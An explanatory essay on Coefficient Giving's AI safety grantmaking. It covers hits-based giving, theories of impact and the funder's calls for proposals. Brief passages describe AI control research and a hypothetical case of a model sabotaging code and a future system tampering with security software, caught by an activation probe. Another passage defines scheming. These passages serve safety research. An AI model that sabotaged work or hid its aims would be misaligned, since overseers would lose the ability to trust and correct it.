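# Hits-based giving and explicit theories of impact in AI safety funding

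## The funder and the two ideas

Coefficient Giving is an American grantmaking organisation and the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophes. It was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It also funds global health, farm animal welfare and housing reform. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It had given away about $7 billion by September 2026, according to *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), an interview with its chief executive, Alexander Berger.

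Two ideas bear on how it chooses AI safety projects, and they sit awkwardly together. One is hits-based giving: funding many projects that will probably fail, in the expectation that a few very large successes will outweigh the failures. The other is the theory of impact, an account of the steps by which a project's activities would lead to its final goal. (Many funders say "theory of change" for the same thing.)

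### From GiveWell Labs to Coefficient Giving

The organisation grew out of GiveWell, which Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld launched in 2007 to recommend charities with strong evidence behind them. Moskovitz and Tuna had a foundation, Good Ventures, and needed someone to work out where its money should go. In a piece from Stanford PACS, a university centre for the study of philanthropy, Tuna explained that the couple chose to partner with GiveWell instead of hiring foundation staff, and that they always meant other donors to use the research too.

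The partnership started in 2011 under the name GiveWell Labs. It became the Open Philanthropy Project in August 2014 and dropped the word "Project" around December 2019, according to the entry *Open Philanthropy* on the EA Forum. The forum is a discussion site for effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible. The legal separation from GiveWell took effect on 1 June 2017. By then the two had little in common as givers. In *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization*, Karnofsky (2017) wrote that Open Philanthropy had dropped GiveWell's emphasis on evidence-backed, scalable charities. It looked for important, neglected causes where money could help, often focused on the potential upside, and was comfortable with debatable judgement calls. He also worried that its more debatable grants could hurt GiveWell's reputation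 for thoroughness.

The funder took its latest name, Coefficient Giving, on 18 November 2025. It presented the change as part of a move towards advising many donors (Coefficient Giving, 2025), though Good Ventures remains its largest partner by far. Berger reported in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that it directed more than $1 billion in 2025, of which a little over $200 million came from donors other than Good Ventures.

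The Open Philanthropy Project, then still part of GiveWell, named risks from artificial intelligence a priority cause in March 2015, according to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015). It made its first AI grant that August, giving $1,186,000 to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that was running a research competition with money from Elon Musk. Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute — Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction* describes the grant's purpose as research to keep AI "robust and beneficial". Future of Life Institute's *Summer 2015 Newsletter* (2015) reports that the institute picked 37 research teams and planned to give them a total of $7 million, so Open Philanthropy's share was about a sixth.

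In 2016 AI grants totaled roughly $11 million, out of more than $100 million in all. Half of the AI money, $5.56 million, went to start the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. The rest included $2.4 million for a machine learning institute in Montreal, about $2 million for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and $500,000 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017*, Karnofsky called AI a cause with a very long time horizon and conceded that he could not yet point to any tangible impact.

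### How much money

The funder's commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building (training people and building up organisations) rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and it expects them to pass $1 billion in 2026. These figures come from *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, which Coefficient Giving published around the start of September 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. One grant of $160 million, to a new research organisation called Resolution led by Geoffrey Irving, is nearly as large as the 2024 total.

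In his March 2026 letter, Berger warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically that year because his staff might spend their time creating new organisations that could use more money later.

These figures exclude biosecurity, which received $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million in roughly the first eight months of 2026. Coefficient Giving does not list AI policy among the areas they cover either. Open Philanthropy's *AI Program Update* (2025) lists governance and policy as one of the AI programme's three strands, alongside technical research and capacity building, so total spending on AI is probably higher. Spending on technical safety research alone is much lower. Berger put it at $46 million in 2024 and $157 million in 2025, across more than 200 grants.

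The figures are also commitments, which can cover several years of work. This may partly explain why the numbers for 2026 don't add up. TNW's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026) reported that Berger expects to give away $2 billion in the year, about half of it in a one-off surge for the global health charities that GiveWell recommends. Adding over $1 billion for AI, plus the funding for biosecurity and farm animals, brings the total above $2 billion, so these figures shouldn't be used to calculate AI's share of the budget.

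The AI total is still very large compared with what other funders give. Ten American foundations, in a coalition called Humanity AI, pledged $500 million over five years in October 2025, an average of $100 million a year for all ten. Their aims are also wider than AI safety. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers' Influence* (2025) describes an effort to reduce wealthy developers' control over the technology's direction. Philanthropies closer to Coefficient Giving in outlook, such as Longview Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, each moved tens of millions of dollars for AI safety in 2025, by public estimates. The one newcomer of similar size is the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that holds a large stake in OpenAI. TNW reported that the foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion in 2026, but that sum also covers medical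 research and other causes.

### The path of a grant

Suppose three researchers want funding for a year's salaries and computing to work on activation monitoring, which aims to catch an AI system in a harmful act by reading the numbers inside its neural network as it runs, as well as the text it produces. Activation monitoring was one of 21 research areas in Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* for technical safety research. A request for proposals, or RFP, is a public call for applications on stated subjects, with stated criteria. This one had about $40 million available and closed to ordinary applications in April 2025.

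The researchers start with an expression of interest (EOI), a short application that the funder uses to decide whether to invite a full proposal. In this call the EOI ran to 300 words, and Open Philanthropy expected to answer within two weeks. The full proposal sets out the research plan, organisation, timeline and budget. Coefficient Giving ran a parallel call on AI governance, *Request for Proposals*, which closed in January 2026. Its staff advised applicants to spend no more than an hour on the EOI and expected the full proposal to take two to six hours. They did not plan to give feedback on most EOIs.

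If the proposal looks promising, it goes to a grantmaker, a staff member who investigates and recommends grants. The grantmaker asks what the team would do, why it would matter, what could go wrong, and how the plan would change with more money or less. According to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, a typical investigation takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the applicant's time, and one for a complex or multi-year grant takes four to six months. Under the technical call for proposals, grants were to range from $50,000 to $5 million, and for small ones the proposal and a short video call would probably be enough.

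The grantmaker then writes up the case and seeks approval from senior colleagues, who usually decide within a week or two. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker.

Legally, their approval is only a recommendation. The company that employs most of the staff generally pays no grants itself. It recommends them to a body such as the Good Ventures Foundation or the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which runs its own legal checks before paying. In practice, more than 99.5% of the grants approved internally have been paid, and in most of the exceptions the grantee asked to cancel or postpone. In 2024, the median wait for payment after that approval was 22 days for American non-profits other than universities and 76 days for foreign universities.

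By default, the researchers would not have to write a formal report, though the law requires brief ones from some recipients, including individuals. The grantmaker checks in about every six months, by phone or with a form. As a renewable grant runs out, the grantmaker investigates again, relying more on what the team has done since the last investigation.

Renewals can be much larger than earlier grants. Redwood Research studies AI control, which means safeguards that should hold even if an AI system is working against the people who run it. It received $36 million in November 2025, and Coefficient Giving's grantmakers have since recommended more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI, has a renewal of $68 million over three years, more than double the support it received over the previous four.

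Many grants never involve a public call for proposals. Staff typically find candidates themselves, have a first conversation with them, and write a short note to senior colleagues before asking the candidates for anything detailed.

### Hits and causal paths

Hits-based giving rests on expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose one project has a 90% chance of doing 10 units of good, another has a 2% chance of doing 1,000, and both do nothing if they fail. The safe project has an expected value of 9 and the long shot has an expected value of 20. A funder who cares only about expected value will choose the long shot, even though projects like it fail 49 times out of 50. On this reasoning, Open Philanthropy said in a 2016 essay that it was willing to fund work "more than 90% likely to fail". Berger gave Smith much the same reason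 for the organisation's decision to take up AI: "a low probability, but a really big outcome".

A hit is a grant that does many times as much good as a typical one. Berger's example in AI safety is MATS, a training programme for researchers. It got its first $250,000 in 2019, when it was a side project of some students affiliated with a Stanford initiative, and its first full cohort had five fellows. It now takes around 100 at a time, several times a year. By its own count, more than 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security, but it is harder to tell how much safer their work has made anyone.

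A theory of impact concerns the route to the good outcome, whatever the odds of getting there. In the governance call, Coefficient Giving lists among its criteria a plausible strategy for making a global catastrophe from AI less likely or less severe, and activities that fit the strategy. In the technical call, Open Philanthropy warned applicants that it might ask them to connect their proposals to the dangers it had described, chiefly that of AI systems with goals that conflict with those of their developers and users. For the three researchers, an answer might run like this:

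1. The team gets AI models to slip hidden flaws into computer code, and trains a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to tell sabotage from honest work.
2. The probe catches flaws that reviewers miss when they read only the code, and it raises few false alarms.
3. The team publishes its method, and engineers at an AI company reproduce the result and build the probe into the monitoring of their own systems.
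4. Some years later a much more capable system at that company, with goals that nobody meant to give it, begins to tamper with the company's security software.
5. The probe raises an alarm, and staff shut the system down before it can do lasting damage.
6. A catastrophe that would otherwise have happened does not happen.

The grant pays for the first step and gives the team a chance at the second. Every later step depends on people who have never heard of the team, and on a future AI system whose inner workings may be nothing like those of the models in the experiment. Still, the path is legible, meaning that an outsider can understand and check it. A reviewer can question any step, asking for example whether a company would tolerate the false alarms, or whether a probe trained on staged sabotage would detect real sabotage.

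The two ideas seem to conflict here. When Open Philanthropy was new to grantmaking, it asked for very little of this kind. In *Our Grantmaking So Far* (2016), Toner, who managed the process, explained that its criteria required neither a strong track record nor a demonstrable evidence base. Staff usually didn't ask for proposals, but talked to people and then wrote the case for the grant themselves. Berger recalls the early AI grants as "highly speculative" and says that grantees had a lot of freedom to try different approaches. He says Coefficient Giving still has no single theory of change for AI, and he warns his colleagues against the funder's habit of thinking that it has all the answers and treating grantees almost like subcontractors.

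Yet a stranger who answers a public call has to explain how their work would reduce risk, at first in a few hundred words, to a reviewer with many other applications to read. Some of the hits described in the 2016 essay would come from ideas that go against conventional wisdom and expert opinion. Few people appreciate such an idea, often because they cannot see how it would lead to anything good. If a reviewer can follow the explanation in a page of text, reviewers at other foundations presumably can too, so the idea is less likely to be one that everyone else has missed. If the reviewer cannot follow it, the application may contain an overlooked hit or may simply be confused, and the reviewer may be unable to tell which from the page alone.

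## The case for funding work that will probably fail

Open Philanthropy's case for hits-based giving dates from 4 April 2016, when Karnofsky (2016) published *Hits-based giving*. In it, he explained to people who knew him from GiveWell why he meant to break several rules they would expect a careful donor to follow.

He began with two imaginary grants of $1 million. One is certain to prevent 500 premature deaths. The other has a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. Each has an expected value of 500 deaths prevented, so Open Philanthropy would consider them equally promising.

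The example alone gives no reason to prefer long shots. Karnofsky chose numbers that make the two grants equal, and he wrote that the funder had no basic preference for either kind. Most other funders he had met did prefer one or the other.

Grants with the same expected value can carry very different risks of achieving nothing. Suppose a funder makes ten of the long-shot grants, and each succeeds or fails independently. The chance that all ten fail is 0.9^10, or about 35%. There is a 39% chance that exactly one succeeds, which prevents 5,000 deaths, the same number as ten of the safe grants. There is a 26% chance that two or more succeed. A funder would have to make 29 such grants to bring the chance of total failure below 5%.

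A funder of this size makes hundreds of grants a year, so if their outcomes were independent, bad luck would almost never leave it with nothing. But if all the grants address one danger, and there is a 50% chance that the danger isn't real, the chance of achieving nothing is at least 50%, however many grants the funder makes. AI safety grants do share assumptions like this, such as that advanced AI systems could end up with dangerous goals.

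A funder who cares only about expected value has no reason to mind that a grant will probably fail. Karnofsky took that view at a public event in June 2017 (transcript in GiveWell 2017). He called the organisation "risk-neutral" and said it might make ten grants, or enter ten different causes, and be fine with having no impact in nine of them.

### Why long shots might do better

So the case for risk also depends on the long shots a philanthropist can find tending to have a higher expected value than the safe options. Karnofsky gave three reasons to believe they do: the history of philanthropy, philanthropists' freedom, and the example of venture capital.

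Karnofsky takes his examples from the history of philanthropy. The Rockefeller Foundation funded research on farming in poor countries that set off the Green Revolution, a huge rise in crop yields. He cites Wikipedia for the claim that it saved more than a billion people from starvation. Katharine McCormick, a philanthropist and feminist, was by one historian's account the only funder of crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. His last example is the conservative legal movement in the United States, whose donors spent heavily on long-term goals without being able to predict success, and eventually changed the legal profession. He says he picked these cases for the size of their effects, whether or not the effects were good.

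The obvious objection is survivorship bias. People remember the donors whose long shots succeeded, and nobody knows how many similar projects failed for each success. Karnofsky raises this objection in a footnote and replies that he did not pick his examples from a huge pool. Before making the gift, he argues, each of these donors would probably have been on a fairly short list of the most prominent philanthropists interested in the issue.

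That answers part of the objection. If only a handful of big donors cared about contraception and one of them funded the pill, donors to contraception have an impressive record. But Karnofsky chose contraception as an example because the pill succeeded. Someone who picked a hundred issues without knowing how they turned out, and listed the few big donors to each, might find that for most issues none of the donors achieved much.

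He was franker about this a year later, when someone at the 2017 event asked whether hits-based giving had a better historical record than giving based on measured results. He said he didn't know, and that nobody could realistically work out the return on investment because it is too hard to find all the failures. He thought only that there were enough big hits to make the approach "worth a shot".

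The size of the hits is less of a problem. Berger, in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, puts the cost of saving a life through well-studied health programmes at around $5,000. Even if the Rockefeller Foundation's research deserves credit for just one in a hundred of those billion lives, saving that many people at $5,000 each would cost $50 billion. A funder with one such hit could therefore also pay for nearly 50,000 failed grants of $1 million and still save lives at about the same cost as the health programmes. But we can't infer from this history how likely a funder today is to find anything comparable.

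It also doesn't settle how much credit a donor deserves for a success. In *The world's most intellectual foundation is hiring*, Wiblin and Harris (2018) introduced an interview with Karnofsky by claiming that the Green Revolution and the pill only happened when they did because two donors took risky bets. This claim is about timing, so if someone else would have paid for the same research ten years later, McCormick's money made the pill available ten years earlier. That is still an enormous return, but much smaller than if the pill would never have existed without her money.

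Karnofsky's argument from freedom is that philanthropists have less money than governments or investors, but don't need to make a profit or justify their work to a wide audience. They can therefore back ideas that are very new, that take decades to produce results, or that only a specialist would recognise as important. This is a good reason for philanthropists, rather than governments or investors, to fund worthwhile long shots, but it is little help in judging how many long shots are worthwhile.

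A funder's freedom to take such risks may also shrink as it takes on other people's money. In Coefficient Giving's annual letter in March 2026, Berger wrote that growth and work with more donors would bring a "natural and somewhat appropriate temptation" towards caution, but that he wanted to keep making bets that seem weird.

Venture capital funds make most of their money from a few investments, and many of the others fail. Karnofsky thought that philanthropists were, if anything, better placed to work this way because they don't need to make a profit. Yet he had already described two differences between the fields in *Key Questions about Philanthropy, Part 3* (Karnofsky, 2015). First, investors agree that success means profit, while a non-profit can succeed enormously by one person's values and hardly at all by another's. An outstanding leader in a low-impact cause can therefore do everything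 they set out to do and still be a poor choice for a grant. Second, he believed, more tentatively, that a badly run non-profit is more likely to improve than a badly run company, because people who like its goal tend to join it instead of starting a competitor.

He concluded from both differences that a philanthropist should give more weight to a project's strategy, and less to the people running it, than an investor would. This is in tension with his 2016 essay, where he adopts the investor's tolerance for failure but also recommends something close to the investor's habit of betting on people.

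*How many hits does hits-based giving get*, a forum post whose author offered $1,500 to have the question studied, also casts doubt on the comparison with venture investing. It suggests that investors' success stories may reflect survivorship bias, and that investment firms may research their bets more thoroughly than Open Philanthropy did. The author's main worry is that a funder who is bad at picking long shots is in effect giving at random, and should expect results near the average for the field. The average project may well do less good than the best global poverty charities, which donors can already find without taking much risk.

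I.e., everything depends on whether the funder can choose well.

### What a hits-based funder gives up

Much of the essay lists what Karnofsky called "anti-principles", rules that make sense for many decisions but that he thought wrong for hits-based giving. By his test, a funder looking for hits should not follow a rule that would have ruled out something like the Green Revolution.

Karnofsky put the demand for strong evidence at the top of the list. Good evidence usually takes sustained effort and money to produce, so an idea that has it has probably already had plenty of attention, and one more donor is less likely to make a huge difference. Some work, such as an attempt to change a law or a programme of basic research, is also very hard to test in advance. He believed that most past hits lacked strong evidence that directly predicted their success.

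The argument is sound but incomplete, because bad ideas lack evidence too. A funder who stops requiring evidence lets in neglected good ideas along with everything that other funders rejected for sensible reasons, and needs another way to tell them apart.

He also did not expect to be able to justify every grant fully in writing. He feared that staff would think ahead to the public write-up and avoid grants whose case was complicated or rested on information too scattered to summarise. He gave the example of the funder's work on macroeconomic stabilisation, meaning policy to limit recessions and inflation. The subject is very important but hard to explain, and he believed this difficulty was partly why it lacked other funders. So he had other staff prepare the internal write-up for publication only after the decision-makers had approved the basic idea.

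Karnofsky still wanted the public to see his main premises, the pros and cons as he saw them, and the process behind a grant. He wanted readers to know what they would have to look into to reach a confident view of their own, but he accepted that many would finish a write-up unsure whether the grant was a good idea.

Karnofsky's other rules include not deferring to experts or conventional wisdom, though he thought it a bad sign if no expert agreed with him, and not going out of his way to avoid controversy. He also would not put extremely high weight on avoiding conflicts of interest or intellectual bubbles. He noted that he lived with friends who shared his interest in effective altruism, and that a rule against friends advising him or asking for money would have shut out some of the people whose opinions he valued most. His safeguards were to disclose such ties to the decision-makers, look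 hard for counter-arguments, and get the views of staff without such ties.

Karnofsky acknowledged that a funder who follows his advice will often look overconfident and underinformed to outsiders, and will run a real risk of being so. But if good hits-based giving looks like bad judgement from outside, the funder learns little from outsiders' complaints of bad judgement. Karnofsky tried to reduce this problem by distinguishing a hits-based mentality from arrogance. An arrogant funder is certain of being right, jumps to conclusions, and in the worst case deceives or coerces people for the sake of the goal. A funder with the right mentality admits doubt, studies the case against its own ideas, and keeps to ordinary ethics. Outsiders can check some of this behaviour, but a modest, honest, well-read funder can still pick the wrong projects.

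### Choosing people and picturing outcomes

Karnofsky replaced the discarded rules with working principles, which he offered without much confidence because hits are rare and hard to predict. To avoid crowded areas, staff should look for problems that are important, neglected and tractable, know the other funders in a field, and hesitate over anything that seems a natural fit for one of them. Another principle is that the person who understands a cause best should largely decide what to fund in it, because a compromise among many people tends to be defensible but is unlikely to be extraordinary.

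Karnofsky applied the same thinking to grantees. Where possible, he wanted to support strong leaders with few or no conditions, rather than pay unremarkable people to carry out plans that appealed to the funder. In his ideal grant, a trusted staff member who knows a cause deeply is very excited about someone with an unusual approach that few others appreciate. The idea sounds strange at first, but when Karnofsky asks about gaps in the case and ways it could fail, the staff member has already thought about them.

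In that arrangement, the staff member does a good deal of explaining, in conversation with a boss who is willing to be persuaded. The person with the idea doesn't have to convince the public or a stranger reading an application.

A year later, Karnofsky (2017) wrote in *Projects, People and Processes* that even when a grant was mainly a bet on people, he found it helpful to have an outline of the projects they planned. It helped him judge whether their goals matched the funder's and whether the money would let them do much more than they could otherwise. Once the plans seemed sensible, the funder tended to give the money without conditions, in case the plans changed.

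Karnofsky's other main tool was to picture the best and worst plausible cases. Ideally, staff would put a probability on every outcome, but they usually can't, so they ask how much good a project would do if it fully achieved its long-term goals and how much damage it could do if it were misguided. The funder uses the best case as a rough measure of importance and the worst case to decide how cautiously to proceed. He thought it worth aiming at goals that seem nearly impossible, because goals often turn out to be more achievable than they look early on.

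Karnofsky's shortcut works well for comparing causes, whose best cases differ a lot, but it helps much less within AI safety. Almost any project in the field can claim the same best case, that it helps prevent a global catastrophe. A strong proposal is more likely than a weak one to make a difference, and the shortcut leaves out that probability.

### The 2025 rewrite

Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* is a successor to the essay. It has no named author and includes a note that it draws on an article from 2016. Coefficient Giving's list of posts dates the page 18 November 2025, the day the organization changed its name. New pages on choosing causes, cost-effectiveness and dividing money between worldviews have the same date.

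| Subject | 2016 essay | 2025 page |
|---|---|---|
| Expected-value example | 500 deaths prevented for certain, or a 10% chance of 5,000 | The same |
| Results to expect | A few enormous successes make up for a large number of failures | Some grants achieve nothing, many do about as well as expected, and a few do a disproportionate share of the good |
| Historical hits | Green Revolution, the pill, conservative legal movement | Green Revolution, the pill, polio vaccine |
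| Survivorship bias | Footnote | No mention |
| Strong evidence | Not necessary | Not necessary, but grantees need a clear strategy and goals |
| People | Strong leaders, with few or no strings | People with strong track records |
| Errors in estimates | Precise estimates are often impossible | Estimates are probably too optimistic |
| Justifying grants in writing | Staff should not expect to do so fully, but should be open about their thinking | No mention |
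| Conflicts of interest | Disclose them, but don't avoid them at all costs | No mention |

Coefficient Giving has kept most of the argument. It still appeals to history, philanthropists' freedom and venture capital, and still tells its staff to look at best and worst cases and not to wait for consensus. It now treats Karnofsky's point about the neglect of risky ideas as a separate reason. It also describes some of its successes, none of them in AI safety, and a few disappointments, such as gene-drive research against malaria that has advanced the science but not yet saved lives.

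The list of anti-principles and the long passages on openness and arrogance are gone. A short paragraph on acting "decisively but not overconfidently" covers some of the same ground. It tells staff to state their uncertainties, forecast the odds of success and track how those forecasts turn out.

Coefficient Giving suspects that its models and intuitions are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic, and adds that failed bets can have real downsides. It concludes that uncertainty can be a practical reason to favour a lower-risk grant even when a riskier one has a high estimated expected value.

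Of Karnofsky's two grants, the long shot is more sensitive to errors in its estimated chance of success. If its true chance is 5% and the funder has estimated 10%, its expected value falls from 500 deaths prevented to 250, half that of the safe grant. If the funder makes the same five-point error about the safe grant, and its true chance is 95%, its expected value falls only to 475. The funder is also unlikely to learn of the mistake quickly, because ten failures in a row are only weak evidence that the estimate was too high. They will happen 35% of the time if the true chance is 10%, and 60% of the time if it is 5%. A funder who chooses the grants that look most promising from many rough estimates will also tend to choose ones whose estimates are too high.

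All of this corrects the estimates that go into expected-value reasoning without contradicting the reasoning itself. It counts most against the kind of grant that the 2016 essay was written to defend.

The change most relevant to theories of impact is that Coefficient Giving now demands "a clear strategy and goals", though it still doesn't require conventional proof that an idea will work. It tries to fund only grantees whose outputs are legible, and its staff don't fund a project if they aren't sure what success would look like. Karnofsky set no such condition for his ideal grant in 2016.

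### How much of the change was new

The funder's descriptions of how it worked between 2015 and 2019 suggest that its shift from trusting people to insisting on plans was smaller than it appears from the two texts alone.

Staff asked about success from early on. In Toner's account of the grantmaking process, one of the first questions about any grant is what the funder expects or hopes it will achieve. By June 2017, the internal template included "What would success look like?", a question about how to decide on renewal, and a space for forecasts with probabilities. In Karnofsky's example, a campaign for farm animals in India, staff might give an 80% chance that at least one company would make a major pledge within two years, and later score the forecast.

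Someone at the same event asked how this could work for global catastrophic risks, where the final goal is that something does not happen. Karnofsky suggested using an intermediate goal. For AI, staff could count the people working on safety research, count again two years later, and ask the funder's technical advisers how good the people and their papers were. A project could therefore have a clear picture of success and outputs a grantmaker could check, without anyone tracing a path from a research paper to a catastrophe averted. The 2025 wording seems to allow this too, since "legible outputs" is a weaker requirement than a full theory of impact, though the funder asks for more than outputs in its calls for AI proposals.

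*Questions We Ask Ourselves Before Making a Grant* (Levine, 2019), adapted from the funder's guidance for its own staff, combines both attitudes. Staff should ask how they will evaluate a grant, and what a smart friend would say if that friend thought it would have no impact. They should also be sceptical of their own urge to direct how grantees use the money, and generally avoid elaborate theories of change that need several grantees to work together in highly specific ways. Levine wrote that many of the funder's favourite grants went to someone already excellent at something the field needed, with no conditions attached.

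So the question of what success would look like is at least eight years older than the page that made it a condition, though the condition may be new. In 2015 Karnofsky's write-ups often gave only long-term or very general goals, because he thought such goals appropriate for many kinds of grant. In 2017 he was willing to let programme officers put up to 10% of their money into grants whose case he and Tuna could not see at all, as long as the possible harm was manageable. Such grants could still meet the 2025 rule if the programme officer knew what success would look like and only Karnofsky and Tuna did not. Coefficient Giving writes that experienced staff can still approve some discretionary grants quickly, and mentions one approved three days after it was proposed.

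Other differences look more like real changes of mind, including one that Berger has described himself. When the organisation first expanded beyond GiveWell's work, he expected the best grants to be either very safe or very risky. He thought funders should avoid the middle, where grants carried some risk and gave poor feedback but had no enormous upside. He now thinks a funder can do a great deal of good at any level of risk, including through policy advocacy and scientific research of moderate risk. This fits the new expectation that many grants will turn out about as planned, which is hard to reconcile with a portfolio made up mostly of failures.

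The early criteria did not require a track record, so the preference for one is also a shift, at least in emphasis. Coefficient Giving now says that one of its most consistent findings is that past performance predicts future results. This could matter in AI safety, a young field where few people have long records, but the page leaves room for "insight" as well as execution, and for researchers with speculative ideas.

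Open Philanthropy became less open years before the text changed. By March 2017 it had stopped writing in detail about every grant, and by 2019 it had stopped publishing its forecasts. A commenter in *Eric Dalva's quick takes*, a thread on the EA Forum, wrote that the renamed organisation features only selected grants on the pages of its individual funds. Karnofsky had excused his staff from fully justifying their decisions in public, and in return had promised outsiders enough of the reasoning to question it. The 2025 page omits both statements.

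On strategy and goals, the new page mostly makes public the questions staff were already asking in private, and states them more strictly. Some of the strictness may be meant to reassure new donors that somebody checks the plans, since Coefficient Giving published the page on the day it presented itself as an adviser to many donors. The proposals that staff rejected because they could not picture success would show how strictly they apply the rule, but Coefficient Giving does not publish those.

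## What applicants must explain and who draws up the plan

Applicants to a public call must supply their own strategy, but when a funder recruits someone to start an organisation, its staff may have already drafted one. In 2026 Coefficient Giving moved some of its effort from public calls to recruiting, most visibly in AI governance, so it now writes more of the theories of impact that it used to ask applicants for.

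### The governance call

Open Philanthropy launched its AI governance call for proposals in July 2024 with a forum post, *Announcing Open Philanthropy's AI governance and policy RFP*, and hoped to keep it open indefinitely. Applicants could request funding for research, training, general support (which an organisation may spend as it sees fit) or other projects. Staff judged each application as a whole but published six main considerations.

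| Criterion | What staff want to know |
|---|---|
| Theory of change | Could the strategy plausibly make an AI catastrophe less likely or less severe, and do the activities follow from it? |
| Track record | Has the applicant run similar projects well, or shown promise of doing so? |
| Strategic judgement | Does the applicant decide well under uncertainty or time pressure, explain their reasoning, and care how large an effect is? |
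| Project risks | Has the applicant picked out the failures and harms that matter most? |
| Cost-effectiveness | Is the budget reasonable, counting costs to other people, such as evaluators' time? |
| Scale | Is the request a sensible size for a first grant? |

At the EOI stage, staff looked mainly at theory of change, track record and strategic judgement. They examined risks, budget and scale mostly at the full proposal stage.

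The list of criteria doesn't separately mention the probability of success or the size of the possible gain, though it isn't exhaustive and a grantmaker can consider both. The wording still matters for long shots, because a strategy can be plausible and probably fail if each step might happen but all of them together are unlikely to. Read literally, the theory-of-change criterion excludes projects that applicants can't explain, but not improbable ones. Coefficient Giving was also fairly relaxed about risk. It didn't expect projects to be safe, and it preferred applicants who could say which risks deserved attention over those who listed every risk they could think of.

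For research, it suggested asking whether any of the most likely findings would have concrete implications for strategy or policy. Suppose a legal scholar wants to know whether airlines report more near-misses when the law protects them from punishment. If they do, a law on AI incidents should perhaps offer AI companies similar protection. If they don't, its drafters might rely on inspections instead. The study passes because its findings would change the advice. A history of aviation law would do badly on this test if none of its possible findings would change the advice, however good the scholarship. The scholar's theory of impact is only two or three steps long, and the scholar doesn't have to show that a legislature will pass the law.

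Training programmes could qualify with less explanation. Coefficient Giving expected the ones it supported to have either a solid track record or a compelling case that they would help to prevent a catastrophe, so a team with good past results could perhaps win funding with a thin argument.

Coefficient Giving set a higher standard for general support than for project grants, because a request for unrestricted money is broader and harder to assess. It wanted to see a proven record, competent financial management, and plans that closely matched the organisation's past successes. It expected organisations planning something quite different to ask for a project grant. Under the governance call, the organisations most likely to get unrestricted money were therefore the ones least likely to use it for something new. This is in tension with the 2016 essay, whose ideal grantee had an unusual approach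 and few restrictions on its funding.

New organisations with broad aims were generally out of scope. Staff thought a young organisation should become good at one thing before taking on others, though they would consider a new organisation built around a single well-defined project. First grants were usually $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years, and successful grantees could then ask for more. Coefficient Giving preferred other funders to handle anything below $200,000 a year, but people those funders had rejected could still apply.

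By 16 October 2024, three months after the launch, applications had overwhelmed the staff. Open Philanthropy kept the call open but raised its standards, and warned that it would now reject some applications that it would previously have taken further. An application rejected after that date might have been good enough in August, so a rejection didn't necessarily mean that the theory of change was poor.

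Coefficient Giving also told applicants that they would have better odds if they knew how it thought about AI, and pointed them to some reading. It added that it expected many strong applicants to disagree with most of its staff. This hints at the larger question of how much of an applicant's theory is their own.

### The technical call and its moonshots

Open Philanthropy announced its $40 million technical call in *Open Philanthropy Technical AI Safety RFP* (2025). It urged people to send the 300-word expression of interest even if they weren't sure their project fitted, partly to learn how much demand there was for funding. Some applicants received a "revise and resubmit" reply, so an unclear expression of interest didn't always lead to rejection.

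Whether an applicant advanced depended partly on the research area. In Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), a guide to the 21 research areas ("TAIS" stands for technical AI safety), staff put a star beside their eight favourites and a dagger beside three areas where they would have a high bar. The other ten, including activation monitoring, have neither mark. Staff advised applicants who were unsure which area to choose to avoid those with a dagger.

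Coefficient Giving states in its call, which is still online, that the areas are "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with", and it didn't offer them as a ranking of what matters most. This is a sensible use of reviewers' time, but it means that how much applicants must explain depends on what the reviewers already know.

The funder's staff have already decided that activation monitoring is worth studying and have written down why, so the three researchers who want to work on it can use their 300 words to explain why their experiments are good. For many areas, the guide also includes example projects. In effect, the funder has written the later steps of these applicants' theory of impact, and the applicants fill in the earlier ones.

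Someone with an entirely new idea has to write all of it. Such ideas belonged in an area called "new moonshots for aligning superintelligence", marked with a dagger, which covered new ways to give AI systems far more capable than people the goals that their developers intend. Applicants needed a strong record of progress in some difficult field where researchers get little feedback, and any specialist knowledge that the work required. They had to explain why the agenda would meaningfully reduce risk, and in particular how it would deal with scheming, in which an AI system hides its real aims and behaves well until it can act on them. The agenda could either reduce the danger of scheming or avoid the problem altogether, "if all the research bets pay off".

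The "if" makes this a fair thing to ask of a long shot, because the applicant has to describe the value of success but can leave aside its probability for the moment. A researcher who thinks an idea has a 2% chance of working can answer honestly, without pretending that the chance is higher. But Open Philanthropy also wanted a strong case that the agenda's central problems were tractable, with some opportunity to test progress against the real world. That is much harder to provide for an idea nobody has tried.

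Open Philanthropy gave two reasons for the high bar. Work of this kind had failed to make clear progress, especially towards methods that could compete with current AI systems in their use of computing power. Staff also admitted they might lack the expertise to tell useful proposals from misguided ones.

The lack of progress is a reason to expect less from the average moonshot. The lack of expertise is a problem with the reviewers, and it would apply even if some proposals were excellent. A high bar keeps out bad proposals only if reviewers can tell which ones meet it. If they can't judge the idea, they will probably rely on things they can judge, such as the applicant's record and whether the explanation is easy to follow. An unknown researcher with a correct but strange idea would do badly on both.

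Planning grants offered a partial remedy. Open Philanthropy expected to consider them for moonshots, paying applicants for three or six months to write about their proposal in more depth, talk to advisers, find partners and, in rare cases, run a small pilot. This is a sensible way to treat an idea that doesn't fit in 300 words, because the funder gets a better explanation before deciding whether to fund the research. The applicant still has to get through the EOI first.

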